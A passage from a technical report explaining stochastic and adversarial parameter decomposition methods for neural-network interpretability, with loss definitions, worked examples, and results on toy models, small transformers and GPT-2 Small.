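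A plain cut-off would have a derivative of zero outside that range, so a wrong prediction could get stuck there. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore give the function a slight slope beyond the limits. When the function sets masks, it can go slightly below 0, since a small negative mask is harmless for a subcomponent with no effect. It cannot go above 1, because amplifying a subcomponent in use would change the output. When the function is used in the importance penalty, it can go above 1 but not below 0, so that negative importances cannot reduce the penalty.

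### The remaining losses and the training step

No one can check infinitely many mask combinations, so SPD draws $S$ random ones and compares the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x,W'^{(s)}),\,f(x,W)\big).$$

$D$ is the squared error for the toy models and would be the KL divergence for a language model. One draw per step turned out to be enough. This loss is noisy, though, because every subcomponent in the network gets a random mask at once. A second loss masks only one of the $L$ matrices at a time and leaves the others intact:

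$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x,W^1,\dots,W'^{l,(s)},\dots,W^L),\,f(x,W)\big).$$

Predicting an importance of 1 for everything would satisfy both losses perfectly, since nothing would ever get ablated. The importance-minimality loss pushes the predictions down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g^l_c|^p,\qquad p>0.$$

Sparse autoencoders usually need $p\le 1$ in a penalty like this. With $p=2$, splitting a latent of strength 1 into two of strength ½ would cut the penalty from 1 to ½. Splitting a subcomponent in SPD doubles the penalty instead, because both halves are still necessary and so each has an importance of about 1. Most of the experiments used $p=2$.

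The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}$. One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs. Store its outputs and the activations that enter each matrix.
2. Compute the faithfulness loss, which needs no inputs.
3. For every subcomponent and every input, compute $h$, predict $g$, and add up the minimality loss.
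4. Draw a fresh $r$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and every input, and compute the masks.
5. Run the network with all its matrices masked, and compare its outputs with the stored ones.
6. Do the same with one masked matrix at a time.
7. Add the four losses, and use the gradient to update the read directions, the write directions and the small predictor networks. The target model stays fixed.

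### One step by hand

One example is the transpose of the three-feature matrix $E$, with its three rows as the subcomponents and a ReLU after it. If the first feature is present with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.5, the incoming activation is $(1,\,0.5)$. The full matrix gives $(1,\,0.5,\,-1.5)$, which the ReLU turns into $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$.

Early in training, let the predicted importances be 1, 0.2 and 0. The first mask must then be exactly 1, while the second can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and the third anywhere between 0 and 1. If the random draw is $r=(0.6,\,0.25,\,0.7)$, the masks are

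$$m_1=1,\qquad m_2=0.2+0.8\times0.25=0.4,\qquad m_3=0.7,$$

and the masked matrix is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.4\\-0.7&-0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

It gives $(1,\,0.2,\,-1.05)$, or $(1,\,0.2,\,0)$ after the ReLU. The second output should have been 0.5, so the squared error is 0.09.

A slightly larger $m_2$ would reduce this error at a rate of 0.3. Since $m_2$ rises by $1-r_2=0.75$ for each unit of $g_2$, the loss pushes the second importance up at a rate of 0.225. With $p=1$ and $\beta_3=0.003$, as in one of the published experiments, the minimality loss pushes it down at a rate of only 0.003, so the predicted importance rises. The error would also fall if the second subcomponent grew, but then the subcomponents would no longer sum to the matrix, which the faithfulness loss penalizes. The third importance stays at 0 because the ReLU removes that subcomponent's output whatever its mask is.

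If the subcomponents stay fixed, the squared error for a feature of strength $x$, averaged over all draws, is $x^2(1-g)^2/3$. The sum of this error and the minimality loss is smallest when $1-g=3\beta_3/(2x^2)$, which puts the first importance at about 0.996 and the second at 0.982. A feature weaker than about 0.07 would get an importance of zero, so $\beta_3$ sets the threshold below which an effect is treated as absent. Bushnaq and colleagues note that even a vanishingly small $\beta_3$ would be enough if training had no noise or rounding errors and unused mechanisms had exactly zero influence. Networks that store features in superposition do not meet the last condition, because their inactive mechanisms add small amounts of interference to the output.

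### Why the masks are random

*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* explains why the ablations are random. If each subcomponent were always ablated as far as its importance allows, the small predictors could in effect become part of the computation, by determining which subcomponents to switch on.

Suppose the inputs to the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, lie along four lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Two subcomponents are enough to write this matrix, but at least some of the inputs need both. A cheating decomposition could have one subcomponent for each line. These four add up to twice the identity, so it also needs two filler subcomponents that add up to minus the identity to make the total correct. If the predictors switch on only the subcomponent that lies along the input, that subcomponent alone gives the correct output every time, and the fillers never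 run.

The trick fails with random masks. For the input $(1,0)$, the unused subcomponents also get masks between 0 and 1. The output falls to zero if the draw includes the fillers but not the other lines, and doubles if it includes the other lines but not the fillers. Averaged over all draws, the squared error is one-sixth of the squared length of the correct output, which is large enough to affect training.

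This protection lets researchers make the predictors as elaborate as they like. When a sparse autoencoder has a very powerful encoder, a feature it finds may have been computed by the encoder rather than represented in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues worry less about this with SPD because its predictors only decide how far each component may be ablated. But their argument depends on the random masks exposing every case where the predictors do the network's computation, and random draws seldom hit the most damaging combination of ablations. VPD later added adversarial masks for this reason.

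### What prediction replaced

In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, APD's derivative badly underestimated a component that added 10 to the score of the correct position. SPD's random masks would reveal its effect. If its importance were 0, its mask would fall below 0.3 in three draws out of ten, and the correct position's share of the attention would then drop below about 95%. But causal importance measures how far one can shrink a subcomponent, which is not quite the same as how much it matters. Halving this one would still leave the share above 99%, so SPD would probably give it an importance well below 1 even though the head depends on it.

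SPD also does not need APD's setting $k$, because the number of important subcomponents can vary from input to input. Bushnaq and colleagues see another advantage in how SPD learns. APD trained only the $k$ components it selected, so a component it wrongly left out received no correction, and small changes in the attributions could abruptly alter the selection. In SPD, even a subcomponent with zero importance usually gets a mask above zero, so the gradient reaches it on almost every input.

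APD's simplicity loss also shrank its components. SPD drops that loss and penalises importances instead, so its subcomponents' sizes can match the target. The importances can still end up slightly too low, but an importance of 0.98 only means that a subcomponent can be ablated slightly, not that it must be.

Bushnaq and colleagues relate SPD to causal mediation analysis, a way of finding the intermediate variables through which an input affects the output. Researchers usually choose candidates such as neurons or attention heads in advance, then alter them one at a time to see whether the output changes. SPD learns the candidates during training and alters weights instead of activations.

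SPD's definition of importance also differs from the usual one when subcomponents are redundant. Suppose two subcomponents do the same job and either one is enough. The usual test ablates one at a time, which changes nothing, so neither counts as important. SPD's condition also covers ablating both, which would break the output, so at least one must count as important, but the condition doesn't determine which. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* lists networks with many redundant modules among the open problems, and this ambiguity suggests why they could be hard to decompose.

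### Results on the superposition toys

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested SPD on the two versions of the toy model of superposition for which APD had produced components that were too short. For the smaller one, they started with 20 subcomponents. Training turned five of them into the five columns of the matrix and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The results were consistent across random seeds.

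They then inserted an identity matrix between the steps that compress and expand the features, to test Braun and colleagues' claim that parameter decomposition does not split a single linear map into ever narrower parts. A good decomposition should use only as many subcomponents for this matrix as it has dimensions. SPD found two in the small model, in addition to five for the features, and ten in the larger one, in addition to 40 for the features. APD failed on these models.

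| Toy | Similarity, APD | Similarity, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

These two measures are the same as in the APD results and describe only the matrix that compresses the features. The shrinkage has almost disappeared, and in one case the subcomponents are about 3% too long. The two subcomponents of the identity matrix have no meaning separately, since many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. They count as one mechanism because they are important on the same inputs, in this case all of them.

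### Residual networks with one, two and three layers

The compressed-computation toy model was a less clear-cut test because nobody was sure of the correct decomposition for half of its weights. Its matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the residual stream to 50 neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the neurons back to the residual stream. SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each matrix. In $W_{\text{in}}$, each subcomponent became important for a different one of the 100 inputs, and its connections to the neurons closely matched the target model's. In $W_{\text{out}}$, SPD found 50 subcomponents, and even a single active input made many of them important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one block of rank 50.

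APD had split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts, one per input. Before running SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues thought either answer might be right. They now think APD's answer was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen.

There is a good argument for the single block. One hundred patterns of activity over 50 neurons must overlap, so a part of $W_{\text{out}}$ made for one input would also respond to others. No ReLU follows $W_{\text{out}}$ to remove this overlap, so ablating the part would change the output. SPD's subcomponents also match the target more closely than APD's components did, and they don't include parts of a second function. But SPD's result on $W_{\text{out}}$ helped determine what counted as the correct answer, so it is weaker evidence for the method than a match with an answer fixed beforehand. Finding 100 subcomponents in $W_{\text{in}}$ is not strong evidence either, because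 SPD started with exactly 100.

SPD started with more spare subcomponents in the deeper networks, including 400 per matrix in the two-layer one. There it again found 100 components for the input matrices, each spanning both layers, and one rank-50 block for the two output matrices together, but the subcomponents' connections were systematically a little stronger than the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this but suspected poor settings.

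A new three-layer network computes 102 functions with 17 neurons in each layer. APD could not handle networks this deep. SPD started with 500 subcomponents per matrix and used larger predictors with 128 hidden neurons. It found 102 components that each spanned three layers, plus one output block of rank 51. Results on both deeper networks depended on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues used the known answers to group subcomponents from different layers into components, so these experiments don't show that the groups could be found without those answers.

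The minimality weight $\beta_3$ still needed some care. When it was too low in the one-layer network, a single input made several subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ important. When it was too high, the importances fell far below 1, the reconstruction got worse, and $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as it had under APD. A bad setting can therefore produce a neat but incorrect decomposition. The poor reconstruction is a warning sign that researchers could also see in a network whose mechanisms they don't know.

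$\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 1 in every experiment, whereas APD needed a different balance of losses for almost every toy model. In the experiments with $p=2$, $\beta_3$ ranged from 0.000005 to 0.0001. Goodfire still describes the method's sensitivity to its settings as "non-trivial".

SPD's published experiments do not include the hand-written trigonometric network, on which APD did worst. That network would have been a valuable test of whether SPD fixes APD's errors.

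### The saving in memory

A rank-one piece of a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns takes only $a+b$ numbers, compared with $ab$ for an APD component. In the one-layer residual network, each subcomponent of the 50×1,000 matrices takes 1,050 numbers, and its predictor takes another 49. Two hundred subcomponents and their predictors take about 220,000 numbers, roughly twice as many as the weights they decompose. APD's 130 components took 13 million, 59 times as many.

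The reduction in size depends on how many spare subcomponents one starts with. In the two-layer network, SPD's 1,600 subcomponents and their predictors took about 1.7 million numbers, about 12 times fewer than the 20 million in APD's 200 components. The reduction per subcomponent is greater for larger matrices. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small measures 768 by 3,072, so a full copy takes 2.4 million numbers, more than 600 times as many as the 3,840 in a rank-one subcomponent.

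SPD saves less on running time. With one draw per step, the layerwise loss needs one run of the network for each matrix, on top of one run with everything masked and one run of the target model. A model with 24 matrices would need 26 runs per step, still far fewer than the backward passes APD's attributions would need on a language model. Goodfire thinks SPD may be competitive with sparse autoencoders and similar methods in the compute it needs.

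### What the toys can show about language models

The toy results are good evidence that SPD works when a network has sparse, separable mechanisms that fit its assumptions, but they provide much less evidence about whether a language model has such mechanisms.

It is unclear whether SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix's larger dimension. In an online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a critic argued that it never could. If so, SPD would miss most of the concepts in an MLP layer that used 200 neurons to handle 500 concepts read from a 100-dimensional stream. A co-author disagreed but conceded that none of the toy models demonstrates the contrary. In the toy models of superposition, SPD finds five subcomponents for a 2×5 matrix and 40 for a 10×40 matrix, which is more than the rank but no more than the larger dimension. The co-author's only counterexample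 was a matrix from a tiny language model that had yielded far more, and he described that result as very preliminary.

The same critic considered it a failure that SPD left $W_{\text{out}}$ whole. The output matrix of every MLP layer in a transformer has a direct path through the residual stream to the final scores, with no ReLU in between, so SPD might leave all of these matrices as large blocks that nobody can interpret. The author replied that networks computing in superposition probably do use $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single map, because giving each computation its own part of it would create a lot of noise. On this view, a large block would be the correct answer. He had believed otherwise until another researcher, Linda Linsefors, corrected him. The toy model cannot show how language models use their output matrices, especially since *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation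 in Superposition* had shown that the toy model's apparent neuron-sharing came from leakage in the residual stream. The author agreed that this made it a weaker test than he had hoped.

The version without the residual connection, which does learn to share its neurons, would be a better test. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition*, a follow-up from 2026, explains most of how that network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix roughly maps that combination back to the matching output. When the researchers moved one input's neuron activity onto another input's combination, the network produced the other input's output. They plan to test APD and SPD on this network but have not yet reported results.

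Other difficulties would arise only in larger networks. Each predictor's only input is how strongly its own subcomponent responds. In an attention layer, a query direction matters only if some key matches it, which can't be determined from the query's strength alone. The predictor would have to mark the subcomponent as important whenever it might matter, making the decomposition look less sparse than it could be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested giving predictors information from the whole network. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* also discusses machinery that a model uses on every input. SPD can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other, so this machinery might remain in one large piece.

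Choosing the settings is also harder when nobody knows the correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that the masked model performs almost as well as the original, and that any remaining error is no larger than interference from inactive mechanisms could explain. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. They also suggest testing SPD on the few mechanisms that people already understand. For example, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors should split into one mechanism per token. If that isn't possible, one could insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as a single block. A planted mechanism may be easier to recover than one the model learned, so passing this test would be encouraging but not conclusive.

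## First uses of the stochastic method on transformers, late 2025 to early 2026

In a transformer, a subcomponent's importance at one position in the text can depend on other positions, which SPD's predictors do not take as input. Christensen and Smith, two independent researchers, changed the predictors to account for this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They reported results for a toy transformer and for GPT-2 Small, which they decomposed using only two sentences.

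### Predictors that use the rest of the text

Their example is the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" is probably more important than the first. But an early value matrix may receive the same vector for both, and a predictor whose only input is that vector must give both the same importance.

Christensen and Smith therefore put a tiny attention layer, with a single head, in front of the predictors. At each position $n$ it mixes in information from the other positions, including where they are. The predictor $\gamma_c$ for subcomponent $c$ then receives this mixture $\mathbf{a}_n$ together with the original activation $\mathbf{x}_n$:

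$$g_{c,n}=\sigma\big(\gamma_c([\mathbf{a}_n,\mathbf{x}_n])\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the cut-off at 0 and 1 from SPD. The extra layer slows training. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, it ran at six steps per second, compared with nine for predictors that take a single number.

They also added a loss that sets every mask exactly to its predicted importance, which gives a less noisy signal than random masks. They kept SPD's random-mask losses, which stop the predictors from taking over part of the computation.

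### Recovering an induction circuit

The first test of the method on a transformer used an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Lily Brown" appeared earlier in a text and "Lily" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Brown". This takes two attention layers. In the earlier layer, attention at "Brown" stores the information that the previous word was "Lily". In the later layer, the new "Lily" attends to the position with that information and copies "Brown" from it.

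The toy version uses sequences of 64 tokens. A marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker. The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers, and a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each matrix and ended up using 16 in total:

| Layer | Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are mainly important |
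|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | 1 | the token to be copied |
| 1 | Key | 1 | the first marker |
| 1 | Value | 1 | the first marker |
| 2 | Query | 1 | the final marker |
| 2 | Key | 1 | the token to be copied |
| 2 | Value | 11 | the token to be copied |

This matches the expected circuit. The second value matrix needs more subcomponents because it transmits which of 128 possible tokens to copy. On average, it uses about five of its 11 subcomponents at a time. The first-layer key subcomponent lines up each token with the position that follows it. When Christensen and Smith withheld the position information from the query of the token to be copied, that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

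The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original weights. Removing all the unimportant ones changes the output by a KL divergence of only about 0.0001. Christensen and Smith also found that SPD matched the output with fewer parts than a simpler method, which splits each matrix by SVD and repeatedly deletes the part whose removal does the least harm.

However, a nearly perfect output does not guarantee the same intermediate steps. The attention pattern in the first layer diverged from the target model's by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Christensen and Smith don't explain the gap, but attention at irrelevant positions may have been free to change because the task only scores the final prediction.

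The toy task is also easier than induction in a language model. The toy model's first layer only has to record that a token follows the marker, and one value subcomponent is enough for that. A real induction head has to work for many different repeated tokens, so the earlier layer must record *which* token came before. That would probably take many subcomponents, and the toy model does not show whether SPD would find them.

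### Two sentences in GPT-2 Small

For GPT-2 Small, Christensen and Smith used the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each. They allowed 768 subcomponents per matrix and trained for 20,000 steps on these two sentences. The predictors received the full activation vector at each position but lacked the extra attention layer, so this experiment did not test the new predictors on a real language model.

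With only two sentences of data, most of the network is unused, and SPD can use the spare weights to build a shortcut that the original network doesn't contain. It can create a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" or "basketball" directly, cancel them with others so that the total still matches the original weights, and mark nearly everything else as unimportant. Christensen and Smith often saw decompositions that kept many subcomponents active in the last layer, which allowed the other layers to be very sparse. A large dataset would expose the shortcut because it would give wrong answers on other inputs.

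Their remedy was to mask a random subset $\mathcal{M}$ of the matrices at each step, while the others keep their original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x\mid W'^{\,l}\text{ for }l\in\mathcal{M},\;W^l\text{ for }l\notin\mathcal{M}),\;f(x\mid W)\big).$$

An invented shortcut now has to work alongside original matrices that already compute the answer in their own way, and it cannot rely on the parts it works with in other layers being present. This experiment weighted the partial losses 100 times as heavily as the losses that masked all matrices at once or one at a time.

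SPD found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences together, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. They caution that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents isn't really absent, because it still spreads its attention evenly over the text.

Three of the 96 were in the first MLP layer and responded only to an athlete's name. Two were active on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original matrix $W$ so that it no longer connected the subcomponent's read direction to its write direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ as the write and read directions scaled to length one, the edit is

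$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat{\mathbf{u}}^\top W\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}\hat{\mathbf{v}}^\top.$$

The edit for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. For Bryant, the probability of "basketball" fell most with edits for both his first and last names, perhaps because "Kobe" already suggests basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. Neither athlete's edits had much effect on the other's sentence. The edits also had little effect on most of 100 unrelated facts generated by GPT-5. After the edit for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

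Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts. Earlier work had pointed to MLP layers nearer the middle of the model, but later researchers showed that one can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it. In support of this, Christensen and Smith deleted the MLP layer where an edit worked best, and GPT-2 still predicted "basketball". They couldn't run the same check on the first layer, because deleting it breaks the model.

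Another possible explanation for the result is that the first MLP layer only assembles the athlete's identity from the tokens of his name, and a later layer looks up his sport. Disrupting the first step would then make "golf" less likely even if the fact were stored elsewhere. The tests on unrelated facts cannot rule this out, and neither can the reversed golf prompt, which does not start from the athlete's name. A better test would be whether the edited model still correctly predicts other facts about Woods, such as his nationality. Decomposing on only two athletes makes the problem worse, because "is Tiger Woods" and "plays golf" are true of exactly the same sentence.

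The study explains two predictions. Nobody had yet decomposed a whole language model. Christensen and Smith describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific. They tested the decompositions with random masks and by fully ablating the unimportant parts, but did not search for the combinations of ablations that would do the most damage.

### Joining pieces from different layers

In the induction toy model, as in SPD's earlier tests, the researchers knew in advance which subcomponents belonged together. Unfamiliar networks require a way to group subcomponents without that knowledge. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* illustrates the usual approach with a bicycle. One would remove each part in every situation the bicycle might encounter, note when the removal matters, and group the parts that matter in exactly the same situations. The brake lever, cable and pads would end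 up together.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, applies a looser version of this to SPD. It compares the importance scores of two subcomponents, $a$ and $b$, over many inputs using the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ab}=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

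Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Suppose three subcomponents in different layers have these importances on six inputs:

| Subcomponent | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
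| C, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.71 between A and B, 0 between A and C, and −0.5 between B and C. The method turns such correlations into a graph whose points are subcomponents, with links between similar ones. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links to divide the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. In this example, A and B would form one group and C would be left out.

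*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that its clustering method recovered the correct groups in synthetic models with known circuits. In small language models, the method found clusters spanning several layers. The inputs that activated these clusters most suggested consistent functions, such as tracking important entities or handling verb tense. The paper presents the clusters as hypotheses to test causally.

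That caution is justified, because subcomponents can be important on the same inputs without working together. If cooking texts always contain both fractions and imperative verbs, the parts that handle them will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. L3D had a similar problem with toy inputs that arrived in groups. To tell whether two parts interact, one would have to ablate one and see whether the other's contribution changes.

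Correlation can also miss parts that work together. Suppose one subcomponent is important on half of all inputs and another on only 2%, all within that half. The rarer one may depend completely on the common one, yet their correlation is only 0.14. And if a subcomponent is important on every input, its score never varies and the formula divides by zero. This happens with the two halves of the identity matrix in SPD's toy model, although they plainly belong together.

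The induction circuit is also hard to group by correlation, because its parts are important at different positions. Comparing them one position at a time would give the second-layer query and key subcomponents a correlation near zero or negative, even though each is useless without the other. Comparing whole passages would avoid this but make more unrelated parts look connected. Bushnaq and colleagues later chose groupings by the length of the resulting description instead of by correlation.

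### Decomposing only what a task needs

Grouping cannot help if the individual subcomponents are wrong, and Christensen and Smith's approach of training on isolated prompts can make them wrong. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that a few prompts leave the decomposition underdetermined, because the activations cover only some directions and the subcomponents are unconstrained in the others.

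The matrix from the start of the report shows how much this matters:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the only input in training is $(1,0)$. A subcomponent that writes $(3,1)$ gives the correct output whether it reads from $(1,0)$ or from $(1,5)$, because the input's second coordinate is always zero. The full matrix maps a different input, $(0,1)$, to $(1,3)$. Deleting the subcomponent leaves this output unchanged if it reads from $(1,0)$, but changes it to $(-14,-2)$ if it reads from $(1,5)$.

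Christensen and Smith's edit would be gentler here. It removes only as much as the original matrix contains along the two directions, so the output would become about $(-1.3,\,2.2)$. This may be why they saw few side effects on other facts.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's solution, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on two streams of data. One contains the target inputs that the researcher wants to explain, and the other contains ordinary text. Each matrix gets a set of rank-one subcomponents plus a catch-all component for whatever they leave out:

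$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top+m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_c\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top\Big).$$

With every mask at 1, this is exactly $W$, so parameter faithfulness holds automatically. On ordinary text, the catch-all is always on. On target inputs, an optimiser chooses the masks to do as much damage as possible within the limits set by the importances, and it can remove the catch-all completely. The subcomponents therefore have to reproduce the target behaviour without it.

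The penalty on importance applies to both streams but not to the catch-all. In the small example, a subcomponent that reads from $(1,5)$ would be important on the ordinary input $(0,1)$ and be penalised, while one that reads from $(1,0)$ would not. Training therefore favours the second, which can be deleted without side effects.

On the compressed-computation toy model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 inputs and recovered just the three matching subcomponents in the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500, and five available subcomponents per matrix were enough. They then targeted two prompts in the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the beginnings of common lines of Python code, which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 subcomponents,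 69 of which closely matched subcomponents from separate runs on each prompt. Of those 69, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, and 32 matched both.

The full decomposition of the same model uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on these prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two parts of a matrix can merge into one if they are always active together, in fixed proportions, in the target data. So the 77 subcomponents can accurately describe what the model does on these prompts without being its basic building blocks, and different target data would split them differently.

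A wider target was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, which found 9,972. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. It is clearly specialised, but 0.6 is still a substantial error, since changing an 80/20 prediction to 50/50 gives only 0.19. Some subcomponents had recognisable functions, such as predicting "px" or "%" after a number. Deleting ones specific to CSS made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on the other languages.

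The most convincing evidence came from a larger model with 12 pairs of attention and MLP layers. Vigouroux and Sharkey again targeted the two Python prompts and found 248 subcomponents. Deleting those specific to one prompt erased its completion, "np" or "pd", with a divergence below 0.01 on other text. When they trained on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text or a catch-all, deleting any subcomponent caused heavy side effects.

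Vigouroux and Sharkey also picked two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the write directions within each pair, adjusting the strengths to match. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most predictions on other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the successes from many failed attempts. Training does not reward subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this is better evidence that the model uses them than another low reconstruction error would be. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

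Redundancy remains a problem, as it was for SPD, because the importance penalty favours keeping one of two equivalent mechanisms and leaving the other in the catch-all. To look for these backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the active subcomponents. If the catch-all held a backup, the deletion would do less damage in the full model. In a toy model trained to do the same copying task in two separate layers, they found that the decomposition had missed many subcomponents. They found no sign of missed subcomponents for the two Python prompts but some for CSS, so deleting every CSS subcomponent on the list might not remove everything the model has learned about CSS.

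## Adversarial parameter decomposition, April 2026

SPD checks a decomposition with random ablations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained language-model decompositions this way, an optimiser could still find ablations that did much more damage than random ones. VPD therefore includes such an optimiser in training.

Much of SPD remains. VPD still splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, predicts a causal importance $g$ for each one at every token position, and multiplies it by a mask $m=g+(1-g)\,r$. The number $r$, called a source, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Random sources still supply one of the losses. The full loss has five terms:

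$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{delta}}.$$

| Loss | What it encourages | Weight for the 67-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | correct output under the most damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic | correct output under random masks | 0.5 |
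| Importance | few important subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | subcomponents that do only one job | 0.0001 |
| Delta | subcomponents that sum to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

The adversarial and frequency losses are the main additions.

### Making the sum exact

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the target model's weights. VPD gives each matrix one more part, the delta component $\Delta^l$, which holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, like the catch-all component in Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method. This makes the sum exact by definition. But the delta component can have any rank, so it could hold computation that the subcomponents fail to capture. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at 0 on every input, which lets the masks remove it at any time, whereas the catch-all always stays on for ordinary text. In theory this rule is enough to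 force all useful computation into the subcomponents, but in practice the losses never reach zero, so VPD also penalises the size of the leftover weights with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{delta}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_l\|\Delta^l\|^2$, which is the same as SPD's faithfulness loss.

### A transformer that predicts importance

In SPD, each predictor receives one number, the strength of its own subcomponent's response. VPD replaces these small predictors with a single transformer that receives information from the whole target model. At each token position, it takes the input activations of each of the 24 weight matrices, scales each vector to a standard size, and joins them into one vector of 27,648 numbers. Eight transformer layers process these joined vectors, and a final matrix produces one importance value for each of the 38,912 subcomponents.

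This transformer can also attend to later positions in the text, which the target model cannot. This makes sense because whether a key subcomponent matters at one position depends on whether a later query uses it.

Judging by its published dimensions, the predictor has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A network of that size could learn to do some of the target model's work itself. As in SPD, the predictor only sets lower limits on the masks, so this should show up when the masks vary above those limits. The larger the predictor, the more this safeguard depends on how thoroughly training explores those masks.

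SPD let masks fall slightly below zero so that a subcomponent with zero importance could still learn, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. VPD instead keeps masks at or above zero and passes back 1% of the gradient when doing so would raise an importance stuck at zero. This change largely removed the spurious splitting that SPD showed on the compressed-computation toy model when the importance penalty was too high.

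### What random masks miss

A made-up example shows why random masks are not enough. On a certain input, one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of a possible next token and another subtracts 3, and the predictor marks both as unimportant. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the error is 0. Removing only the one that subtracts gives an error of 3, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. If each subcomponent gets its own random mask between 0 and 1, the average absolute error is 1.

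With 100 such pairs affecting the same score, the errors under random masks partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 12. The worst masks keep every part that adds to the score and delete every part that subtracts from it, giving a total error of 300. The worst error grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the typical random error grows only with its square root. In a model with thousands of subcomponents, random draws will almost never come close to the worst case.

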